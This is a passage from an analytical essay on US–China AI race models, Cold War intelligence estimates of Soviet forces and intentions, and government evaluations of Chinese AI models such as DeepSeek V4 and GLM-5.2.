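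The table would predict low risk for a secret race that the participants believed to be close, so it fits the Manhattan Project, which the paper also discusses, badly. The United States could not see the German programme, feared that it was close, and went ahead with the first nuclear test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead explain the bomb by rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the range was much narrower and the United States was starting to put speed ahead of caution. By then, though, it was also at war with Germany, so enmity had risen too, and we can't tell from this one case how much each factor contributed.

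### The gap and hostility in one formula

When both capabilities are public and the smallest lead always wins, the leader's safety has a simple formula:

Leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

Δ is the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard. The formula follows from the laggard's choice between overtaking and letting the leader win. If the leader picks safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by picking a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/η, and at any higher s the laggard would gain by overtaking.

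With enmity (η) at 0.9 and the capability gap (Δ) at 0.1, the leader's safety is about 0.11, so the chance of disaster is about 89%. Doubling the gap to 0.2 raises safety to about 0.22, and so does halving enmity to 0.45. In this setting, an official who misjudges the capability gap with China by a factor of two makes the same error in estimating safety as one who misjudges Chinese hostility by that factor.

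Δ can be converted into months. Capability and safety share a scale on which 1 is the full gain from dropping all precautions. If dropping them all would save a developer ten months, a Δ of 0.1 is a lead of one month. The leader could then take every precaution only with a lead of at least nine months if η is 0.9, or four and a half months if η is 0.45. Once the lead exceeds the threshold, a more exact figure for either the gap or hostility would not change what the leader does.

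Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states have the same level of enmity, but their derivation uses only the laggard's. If the United States leads, it has to judge how much Beijing would mind losing, which is a question about Chinese aims.

Enmity is different from sincerity about catastrophic risk. In the basic model, both states give a disaster a payoff of 0 and know that a safety of 0.4 means a 60% chance of one, so neither can be ignorant of the danger or pretend to fear it. Sincere fear of disaster would still affect η, because η compares the loss from defeat with the loss from disaster. If Chinese leaders came to think a disaster twice as bad while minding defeat as much as before, η would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. The state ahead in the race could then double its safety, just as it could if enmity had halved.

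A government that thinks a disaster is no worse than defeat has an η of 1. If American officials had put η at 0.9 and then learned this about Beijing, the safety they could maintain with a gap of 0.1 would fall only from 0.11 to 0.10. If they had put η at 0.3, the same discovery would cut it from 0.33 to 0.10. Bad news about Beijing's sincerity therefore changes the leader's choice much more if officials had thought that Beijing feared disaster far more than defeat.

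One extension of the paper's model lets states differ in how much they mind a disaster, which is the closest the paper comes to modeling sincerity. Safety tends to be higher when states mind disaster more on average, but even a state that minds it a great deal cuts its own safety when its rival is careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this extension to compare democracies with autocracies, on the grounds that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, but that is weak evidence about how Chinese leaders regard AI.

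Another extension allows the loser's tests to also cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, since both countries already build and release powerful models. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of going slowly, while its own care determines only part of the overall safety. If winner and loser affect safety equally and η is 0.9, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose a safety level up to 45% lower. US officials would then have reason to study Chinese laboratories' safety practices even if they were sure China would lose the race.

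### What if only one side knows?

Under public information, each side knows the other's capability and knows that the other knows, whereas espionage is usually one-sided. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage to future research, so their result does not show that American intelligence on Chinese AI would raise the danger.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas allow a rough calculation for the extreme case in which the side with the better performance always wins. If each side knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + η, up to 1. Suppose η is 0.9, American capability is 1.0 and Chinese capability is 0.9. The United States chooses 0.53 and China 0.47, so China's performance is 0.43. If US spies discover China's capability and Beijing doesn't suspect it, the United States can raise its safety level to just under 0.57 and still win. If both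 sides know each other's capabilities, the United States has to cut its safety level to 0.11.

| Winner's safety (η = 0.9) | Each side knows only its own capability | Both know both | Only the US knows both, in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| US far ahead (1.0 against 0.2) | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| US just ahead (1.0 against 0.9) | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| US just behind (0.9 against 1.0) | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

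If the United States is ahead and secretly knows the size of the gap, it can always be more careful than it would have been without knowing. The knowledge becomes dangerous when Beijing can also see the gap and reacts to it. In this example, learning privately that China is close behind does no harm, but announcing it does. If the United States is slightly behind, even secret knowledge raises the danger, because it can cut its precautions by just enough to overtake. How Washington handles an estimate may therefore matter as much as whether it has one.

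Real knowledge of AI probably falls between these columns. Some of it is mutual, because companies publish test scores. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that the tests are imprecise. The two governments could look at the same scores and disagree about who is ahead.

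### When a laggard gambles

A narrow gap looks like the main danger when capabilities are public, but this changes if states can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over many rounds. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn. Each state sees how much the other knows.

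If hostility is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a lead keeps the race from escalating. If hostility is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard deploys before it understands the risks, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. In that case, catching up reduces the shared danger, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely.

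The laggard's behavior depends roughly on enmity multiplied by how well its present technology would work if used at once. An enmity of 0.8 and a performance of 0.25 give the same product, 0.2, as an enmity of 0.4 and a performance of 0.5, although enmity and performance must each also exceed a separate minimum. An analyst would therefore want to know what today's Chinese models could achieve if Beijing used them at once. This is a capability in Abbot Smith's sense, and knowing how many months China trails doesn't reveal it.

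Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each deployment carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is ahead. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Better safety is sure to help only once states are deploying their most powerful versions anyway.

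### Estimated time to completion and preventive war

The decision whether to attack a rival's project depends on a different unknown, which is how close the project is to succeeding. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models one state that can invest in nuclear weapons and another that sees its progress only imperfectly. Both the programme's progress and when the observer finds out about it depend partly on chance. Without a deal, the observer attacks only once the weapon seems imminent. Sometimes the rival gets the weapon first, to the observer's surprise, and sometimes the observer fights what the paper calls a "mistaken" preventive war.

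Bas and Coe also find that the progress of real nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most dealings between the states building weapons and the states that might have attacked them. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. Of these models, this one best supports spending on capability intelligence, because the estimate itself triggers the attack. The model assumes a conflict of interest between the two states, so the observer does not need to guess at it.

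Even here, better monitoring can backfire. An observer that trusts its intelligence can wait longer before attacking, which gives the programme more time and may encourage a state to start one. The comparison with AI is also loose. A nuclear test shows that a programme has succeeded, but no single event would show that an AI project had become intolerable to a rival.

Two related models suggest that a refusal to negotiate should be interpreted cautiously. In a separate study, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will reject an early offer and carry on. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) study a country that has imperfect intelligence about an enemy's bomb and can demand inspection or strike. Allowing inspection may harm the enemy a lot or a little,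 and only the enemy knows which. Chinese leaders who turned down an AI agreement might likewise be waiting for better terms or protecting other secrets, so refusal alone would be weak evidence that they did not really fear catastrophe.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a US-Chinese race that includes sabotage and pre-emptive strikes. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does best to sabotage the other. Repeated rounds, destabilising new weapons and the option of striking first all make the contest worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes catastrophic risks that build up over time, so each side's beliefs about those risks matter.

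### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Fear of catastrophe is at the centre of the models that ask whether two rivals could agree to slow down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two countries a choice between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The first to build it gets A, the second gets B, and both pay a cost c if either of them accelerated. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if:

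(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 50 and x is 0.3, the left side is 10. If both countries put the cost below 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, although both would prefer that neither did. If both put it above 10, the situation is stable when both go slowly, but also when both race.

A country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, however high the cost, because in this model the rival's decision has already imposed the cost on both. The United States could consider AGI extremely dangerous and still race if it thought Beijing put c at 5. To decide whether to race, it needs to know Beijing's estimate of the danger, or at least have some way to check Beijing's conduct. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs both common knowledge of the risks and verification. They assume that the two countries see the risks alike,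 which they list as a limitation of the model.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability in almost every economically relevant field. A state can pause, which they assume is fully safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe victory is worth 1, defeat in a winner-takes-all contest is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be much greater than 1.

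Their formulas make it possible to work out how large C has to be. Take a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty (0.1 on their scale). If the two states are level:

- With C below about 1.6, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause is stable, but so is a mutual race, so the outcome depends on trust.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

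If one state has a lead of 0.2, it wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader pauses regardless of what its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard joins the pause only if C is above about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

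They use one value of C for both states, but whether the pause holds depends on the laggard's value. If China trails, the crucial unknown is therefore how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. The gap determines how much fear is enough for the pause to hold: about 1.6 if the two are level and 3.6 if China trails by 0.2. The threshold also depends on hostility. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, making defeat less harmful, the laggard's threshold drops from 3.6 to about 2.2.

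Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They cite open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, an executive order by President Biden, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it may show that the leader in the race is ready to pause, but it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would.

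## What past intelligence estimates got right and wrong

In the worked example, the choice between learning about the capability gap and learning about Beijing's sincerity depended on how often each source was right. The Cold War offers the longest record for checking this, because the United States has declassified many of its estimates of Soviet forces. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, compares dozens of these estimates with what the Soviet Union later built. Garthoff had worked on some of the estimates and later helped negotiate arms control with Moscow, so he had a stake in disputes about them. But most of his evidence pairs a dated forecast with a later count, which leaves little room for bias.

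### The bomber and missile gaps

Between 1955 and 1957, US agencies projected that the Soviet Union would field 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never had more than about 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers. The projections caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". CIA analysts then studied U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet aircraft factories, and by 1958 the supposed gap had disappeared.

By then US officials were worrying about missiles. Until March 1957 the agencies had expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik in October. In December, in what Garthoff calls a somewhat panicked reaction, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in place by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but it had only four in 1961.

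The analysts had some good data, including tracking of Soviet missile tests by radar stations in Turkey and elsewhere. But nobody in Washington knew how well the tests had gone, how many missiles Soviet factories could make, or whether Moscow meant to build them as fast as it could. The analysts had to assume an answer to the last question, and their assumption affected how they interpreted everything else. For example, when the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long time in 1958 and 1959, US Air Force intelligence thought that the missile must be working and that Moscow was already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the Soviets had run into trouble.

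Satellite photographs established in 1961 that the Soviet Union had put only a handful of its bulky first ICBMs into service. Its leaders were waiting for a better missile. Other intelligence supported this, and analysts now recognised the long pause in testing as a sign of unsolved problems. Counting the missiles also corrected a mistake about Soviet intentions.

The Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet ICBMs, and it would operate the American ICBMs built in response. In December 1960 it thought the Soviet Union could have 950 ICBMs by mid-1964. The actual number was 209. The Army and Navy gave the lowest estimates and came closest. This history gives some support for keeping an office that tracks Chinese AI separate from any US project that would get more money or move faster if the race were close.

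### How assumptions about intentions filled the holes

Analysts at the time considered worst-case estimates prudent because underestimating a rival might lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only lead the country to buy more protection than it needed. In the race models, however, a state that overestimates its rival may cut its own precautions, which suggests that this reasoning is wrong for AI.

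Estimates of Soviet intentions had also begun from the worst case. In November 1950, a few months into the Korean War, the agencies warned that Soviet leaders might deliberately start a general war, and that the danger would peak in about 1952. In other estimates, they predicted that Soviet forces would be able to attack in a year and a half or two years, and they kept postponing the date. In January 1952, the agencies finally judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a war deliberately that year. According to Garthoff, none of these judgements rested on concrete intelligence about Soviet intentions. The agencies had mostly followed political leaders' alarm over events in Czechoslovakia, Berlin and Korea.

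US analysts forecast Soviet forces by asking what Moscow would need, and they tended to assume it would need what the United States would in its place. In 1954 they expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, because the US Air Force would have wanted that many to get its bombers across an ocean. The Soviet Union acquired about 70. They also predicted far too few medium-range missiles, because they thought of targets in Europe and Asia as secondary. Moscow did not see these targets that way, and they included American nuclear bases close to Soviet borders.

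The forecasts of Soviet ICBMs then went from too high to too low. From 1963 to 1968 the agencies assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and would not try to match the United States. But the United States had itself decided that deterring an attack took more than 1,000 ICBMs. In 1964 even the Air Force, dissenting from an estimate it found too low, expected the Soviet Union to have no more than 900 ICBMs by mid-1970, when it actually had 1,371.

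| What the agencies forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers (estimates of 1955–57) | 700–800 | about 150 |
| Tanker aircraft by 1959 (1954) | 850 | about 70 |
| ICBMs by mid-1961 (December 1957) | up to 500 | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1964 (June 1961) | up to 400 | 209 |
| Launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles (1960) | 250 | 709 |
| ICBMs by mid-1970 (October 1964) | 400–700 | 1,371 |

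The low forecasts came after satellites had made it possible to count Soviet missiles. Garthoff finds that estimates of existing Soviet forces were generally accurate from the early 1960s on, and that most of the later errors were in forecasts. A photograph can show how many silos a country has today, but the number it will have in five years depends partly on what its leaders decide. A forecast of capability therefore contains a judgement of intentions, whether or not the analyst writes it down. Deciding how much of a lead to give up for safety requires such a forecast, because US developers need to know how strong Chinese models will be at the end of the pause.

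Accurate counts of present forces were still very valuable. In 1962 the agencies unanimously judged that Moscow probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. They were wrong, but U-2 flights found the missiles before Soviet crews had finished installing them. In the introduction to *Intentions and Capabilities*, edited by Steury (1996), Kay Oliver, then the CIA's chief historian, argues that better knowledge of Soviet forces made crises more stable, made the arms competition cheaper and more restrained, and made arms control possible. She was praising her own agency's work, but her point about arms control seems sound, because neither side could have agreed to limit missile launchers if it had been unable to count the other's.

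US agencies learned much less from observation about what Moscow would do with its forces. They watched Soviet troops gather near Czechoslovakia in 1968, Afghanistan in 1979 and Poland in 1980 and 1981. Each time they could describe the build-up but could not say whether the troops would invade. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan but not Poland.

### The threat as a reaction

Garthoff criticizes estimators for treating Soviet plans as fixed. They rarely considered that Moscow might be responding to American weapons and policies, or that a US build-up based on their estimates could increase the threat they were measuring. He blames this partly on their habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive.

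Between 1968 and 1972, the Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers, slightly fewer than the 1,060 the United States had added in the previous five years. Yet US officials and outside experts in the 1970s called the growth of the Soviet missile force unprecedented. The limited evidence suggests that Soviet intelligence made the same mistake and exaggerated Western hostility. In 1981 it began an alert for a surprise nuclear attack that the West was not planning. An American estimate of Chinese AI could go wrong in the same way if it assumed that Beijing's plans would stay the same whatever Washington did about chips.

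### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s led several members of the president's intelligence advisory board to conclude, as Soviet missiles multiplied, that the estimates were complacent. They asked for a rival assessment by outsiders. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The panel, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, received the same data as the official estimators and had twelve weeks to produce a draft. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel acknowledged that this was too little time and that its members were known for holding a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

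Team B charged that the agencies relied too heavily on "hard" data from cameras and listening devices, which reveal weapons rather than purposes. The agencies seemed to have spent more effort on each type of Soviet ICBM than on why Moscow wanted such a force. Analysts needed some idea of that purpose to interpret the arsenal, and they had unknowingly assumed that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, which the panel called "mirror-imaging". For instance, Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts took it for granted that Soviet missiles were only meant to deter. The panel also complained that analysts judged each Soviet weapon separately and so missed the cumulative effect, and that some had played down the build-up to protect arms control talks.

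It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking global hegemony. In its view, Soviet leaders apparently believed that they could fight and win a nuclear war. They wanted as much superiority over the United States as they could get, and the needs of the civilian economy would not hold them back. It also concluded that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also expected a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines, and treated that absence as ominous. It described a relentless build-up just after Moscow had slowed its military spending. The official estimators missed the slowdown too. Until 1982 the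 CIA thought that Soviet military spending had grown by 4–5% a year since 1976, but the true figure was about 2%.

Soviet documents have since shown how far off the estimates of missile accuracy were. The measure is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. It matters a great deal, because only a very close hit destroys a missile in a hardened silo. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compares the American figures with the Soviet ones:

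| Soviet multiple-warhead missiles | US estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed from 1974 | 470 metres, then about 400 after Team B | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

If the American figures were right, the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most US land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Fear of this "window of vulnerability" helped to justify a large US build-up. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union had barely reached that capability by 1991, a decade later than US intelligence believed. The records also suggest that the programme had a different purpose. After a long internal dispute, Soviet leaders had chosen missiles in stronger silos so that enough would survive an American attack to strike back.

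Podvig thinks the panel influenced the later estimates, while Garthoff attributes the accuracy figures to Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 that went better than expected. Either way, the agencies were already overestimating the missiles' accuracy before the panel met.

The panel still has defenders. Stephen Rosen of Harvard, who commented on Garthoff's history when he presented it, accepted that some of the panel's projections were wrong, but thought it had made analysts face the fact that Soviet leaders had different ideas about nuclear war and thought superiority was worth a lot of money. In 2025 NIPP, a US defence think tank, reprinted extracts from the panel's report. The introduction credits the panel with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat, and says that the same analytical mistakes still distort US assessments of adversaries. It doesn't compare the panel's predictions with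 what happened.

The defenders seem right about the method. Mirror-imaging explains the low ICBM forecasts of the 1960s, and even Garthoff uses it to explain why analysts underestimated medium-range missiles. But the estimators' lack of good evidence that the Soviet Union was cautious did not show that it was reckless. The panel replaced one unsupported assumption with another, and its members had been chosen because they already held the new one. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia, regretted that the exercise ended before the two sides had fully debated their differences. Further debate might have shown how little either side knew about Soviet aims.

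### When words were better evidence than weapons

In November 1987 the agencies assumed that the Soviet Union would remain the West's adversary whether or not its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, succeeded. They judged that even the most radical reformers would not end the competition or accept military inferiority, but Gorbachev did both within three years. On 1 December 1988 the agencies reported no convincing evidence of basic changes in how Moscow would fight a nuclear war. Less than a week later, Gorbachev announced he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

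Some of the CIA's own analysts had done better. That June they had written that unilateral cuts had a good chance of happening by the end of the decade. They had followed the published debates among Soviet officers and civilian experts, checked them against secret sources, and concluded that the arguments were more than propaganda. They learned much less from the weapons. The change of intention had appeared in speeches and journals but not yet in the arsenal, because Soviet factories were still working through a five-year plan that predated Gorbachev's reforms.

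A leader who lies about one thing may tell the truth about another. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles he didn't have, but in January 1960 he also announced that the Soviet armed forces numbered about 3.6 million. The latest US estimate at the time was 4.3 million. After a new review, US intelligence agencies agreed that Khrushchev's figure was substantially correct.

### Biological weapons after the 1972 convention

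The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest case against trusting a government's declared fear of catastrophe. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned developing, producing or stockpiling them. The convention provided for no inspections, and Moscow then expanded its programme instead of closing it. It created Biopreparat, which made civilian drugs and vaccines as cover for weapons work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. It worked on smallpox even though Soviet scientists had proposed the global campaign that eradicated the disease and Soviet factories had supplied much of the vaccine.

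In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The US government suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western governments began to grasp the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

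Signing the convention was little evidence of Soviet intentions, since a state that meant to cheat could sign as easily as one that didn't. But Soviet cheating does not prove that Soviet leaders were indifferent to epidemics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly cheating too. If Soviet leaders shared this belief, they may have feared biological weapons but feared being without them more. A spy who reported only that they feared a plague would have been accurate but badly misleading. Likewise, American officials would need to know whether Chinese leaders fear an AI catastrophe and what they would give up to avoid one.

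The case does not support relying on weapons counts, either. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings, but a tank for growing anthrax looks much like a tank for making vaccine, and it took someone from inside the programme to explain what the buildings were for. During the same period, Moscow stayed within agreed limits on missile launchers, which American satellites could count. This is what one would expect if verification encouraged compliance, but the two treaties differed in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that it did.

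### The German atomic bomb

Better knowledge of Germany's capability might have changed the race for the atomic bomb. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. Their warnings helped start the American project. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and their scientists went on working with small experimental reactors. Around the same time, the American project was becoming enormous, still driven largely by fear of a German lead.

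If Washington had known in 1942 that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, it might have spent less or gone more slowly on its own. British intelligence had reached that conclusion by early 1944, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, was unwilling to rely on it. His caution is understandable, because it's much harder to prove that a secret factory doesn't exist than to photograph one that does. In November 1944 an American scientific mission captured documents in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

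By then the answer had little effect on the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he learned that there would be no German bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The project had acquired other purposes, above all the war with Japan, and it continued partly because it was already well under way. Information about a rival is most useful before there are other reasons to keep racing. An accurate report that China was far behind might similarly do little to slow US companies if they were by then racing mainly against each other.

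### What leaders do with estimates

All of this assumes that leaders listen to their intelligence agencies. Yarhi-Milo found that the two often judge a rival by different evidence: agencies by its weapons, and leaders by their own expectations and personal meetings. She found only moderate support for the idea that leaders rely on a rival's costly actions. Those actions swayed some leaders, but colleagues who saw the same action often disagreed about what it meant.

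In the Carter administration, three men drew different conclusions about Soviet intentions from the same events. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was convinced by early 1979 that Soviet interventions in Africa and elsewhere were part of a grand design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw only opportunism, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter had sided with Vance, but the invasion changed his mind. He seems to have taken it personally, because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at a summit six months before. None of the three cited the growth of Soviet forces as the reason for his view. Among the intelligence agencies, by contrast, those that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected Soviet policy to be more aggressive.

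Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their view of Moscow by mid-1988. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, Gorbachev's political reforms and their own meetings with Soviet leaders persuaded them. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until 1987, saw the same concessions but did not change his mind, even after leaving office. The intelligence agencies did not revise their estimate of Soviet objectives until mid-1989.

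British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that Hitler could be relied upon to keep his word. Britain's military chiefs judged German plans largely by German readiness. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942, but it invaded Poland in September 1939.

Yarhi-Milo did not test whether leaders or agencies were right more often. Personal meetings badly misled Chamberlain but served Reagan well, so they are not a reliable way to judge intentions. The agencies' method was also flawed, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, then used the projected forces as evidence of those intentions. An agency that made the same mistake with China could assume that Beijing wants to dominate AI, forecast a huge build-up of computing power on that basis, and then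 cite the forecast as proof of the ambition.

Leaders often ignored the agencies' judgements of intentions. Yarhi-Milo found no sign that Carter, Reagan or their senior advisers used National Intelligence Estimates to reach their conclusions about Soviet aims. Shultz later said he had little confidence in the agencies' reporting on the Soviet Union. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, deferred to the president partly because Carter had met Brezhnev and Turner had not. But in the winter of 1938–39, secret reports that Hitler was thinking of attacking in the west shook most of the British cabinet, although Chamberlain doubted them. Reports of a specific plan may persuade leaders more easily than inferences from an arsenal.

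Policymakers paid more attention to estimates of forces, at least in military planning. Garthoff reports that officials took them very seriously in debates on US defence policy, but Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, doubted that the agency's military intelligence had much overall influence. Still, a president who has met a rival may trust his own impression of him, though he cannot learn how many missiles the rival has that way.

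The value of each kind of intelligence depends on how often a president acts on it. In the worked example, a source on sincerity that is right 80% of the time is worth 7.6 points, and an equally accurate source on the gap is worth 2.8. If a president acts on every report about the gap but on only one in three about sincerity, chosen at random, the source on sincerity is worth about 2.5 points, less than the source on the gap.

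To make matters worse, leaders are most likely to discount the reports that could change their decisions, because those reports usually contradict what they already think. Even a perfect source would be useless to a president who shared Weinberger's outlook. He would refuse an agreement with Beijing unless he learned that its fears were sincere, but would dismiss any report that they were. The same is true of a president who shared Chamberlain's faith in personal assurances, who would sign unless he learned that the assurances were false but would doubt any report that they were.

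### How AI differs from missiles

Satellites could disprove the missile gap because ICBMs were large and needed large launch sites. An AI model is a file, so satellites can photograph only the data centre and its power lines. Those images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, serving customers or standing idle. A laboratory can also copy a finished model quickly, and satellite images don't show how many copies exist.

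Analysts would also learn less from counting AI models than they did from counting missiles. Once they knew a missile's range, accuracy and explosive power, they could calculate what it would destroy. Nobody can work out everything a model can do from its size or the chips used to train it. Testers have to try it on tasks, and even its developers may discover some of its abilities only after they release it.

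Analysts of Chinese AI have an advantage the CIA lacked when it studied Soviet missiles. They can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, whereas Soviet design bureaus never gave American engineers a missile to take apart. But the tests cover only what the company chose to publish. They don't show how much better its unpublished models are, and Cold War analysts used to fill gaps of that kind with assumptions.

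Chinese AI may also be harder to forecast than Soviet missiles were. Soviet missile programmes followed five-year plans, and silos took long enough to build that photographs gave some warning. An AI developer can improve its models with a new training method that photographs wouldn't show, or by distilling a rival's models. Decisions about AI are also less centralised. Moscow decided how many missiles to build, but Chinese companies make many of the choices about what to train and release, and their plans may differ from Beijing's.

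In some ways Biopreparat is a closer parallel to AI than the missile force. The same tanks could make vaccine or anthrax, just as the same AI model may help one user design a drug and another make a pathogen. Finding the building is easier than finding out what the people inside are doing with the equipment, which in the Soviet case took a defector.

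## What is known about Chinese compute, models and timelines

Outsiders can test many of the best Chinese models, but their estimates of how many advanced chips China has differ by large factors. It is even harder to estimate when a Chinese laboratory might reach AGI, because there is nothing yet to count or test.

### How far the models trail

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models for the US government. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, then the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 trailed the best public US models by about eight months.

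CAISI marks models much as examiners mark students. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

Pr(i solves j) = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

CAISI estimated these scores from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, a 400-point lead means about ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving. V4 most closely matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

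DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with US models that were only two months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests:

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |
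| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | No | 46% | 79% |

Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and they choose which results to advertise. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. Its figures also deserve some caution, because it works for one of the two competitors and outsiders can't inspect PortBench, its own test. But CAISI's eight-month estimate is a better guide to V4's general ability than the two-month one.

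In June the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of a US model from six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of one from four months earlier. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability fell between those of two newer versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. But on PortBench, the only software test in CAISI's set that GLM-5.2 could not have been trained on, it scored 42% and the older Chinese model V4 scored 44%, a difference well within the margin of error.

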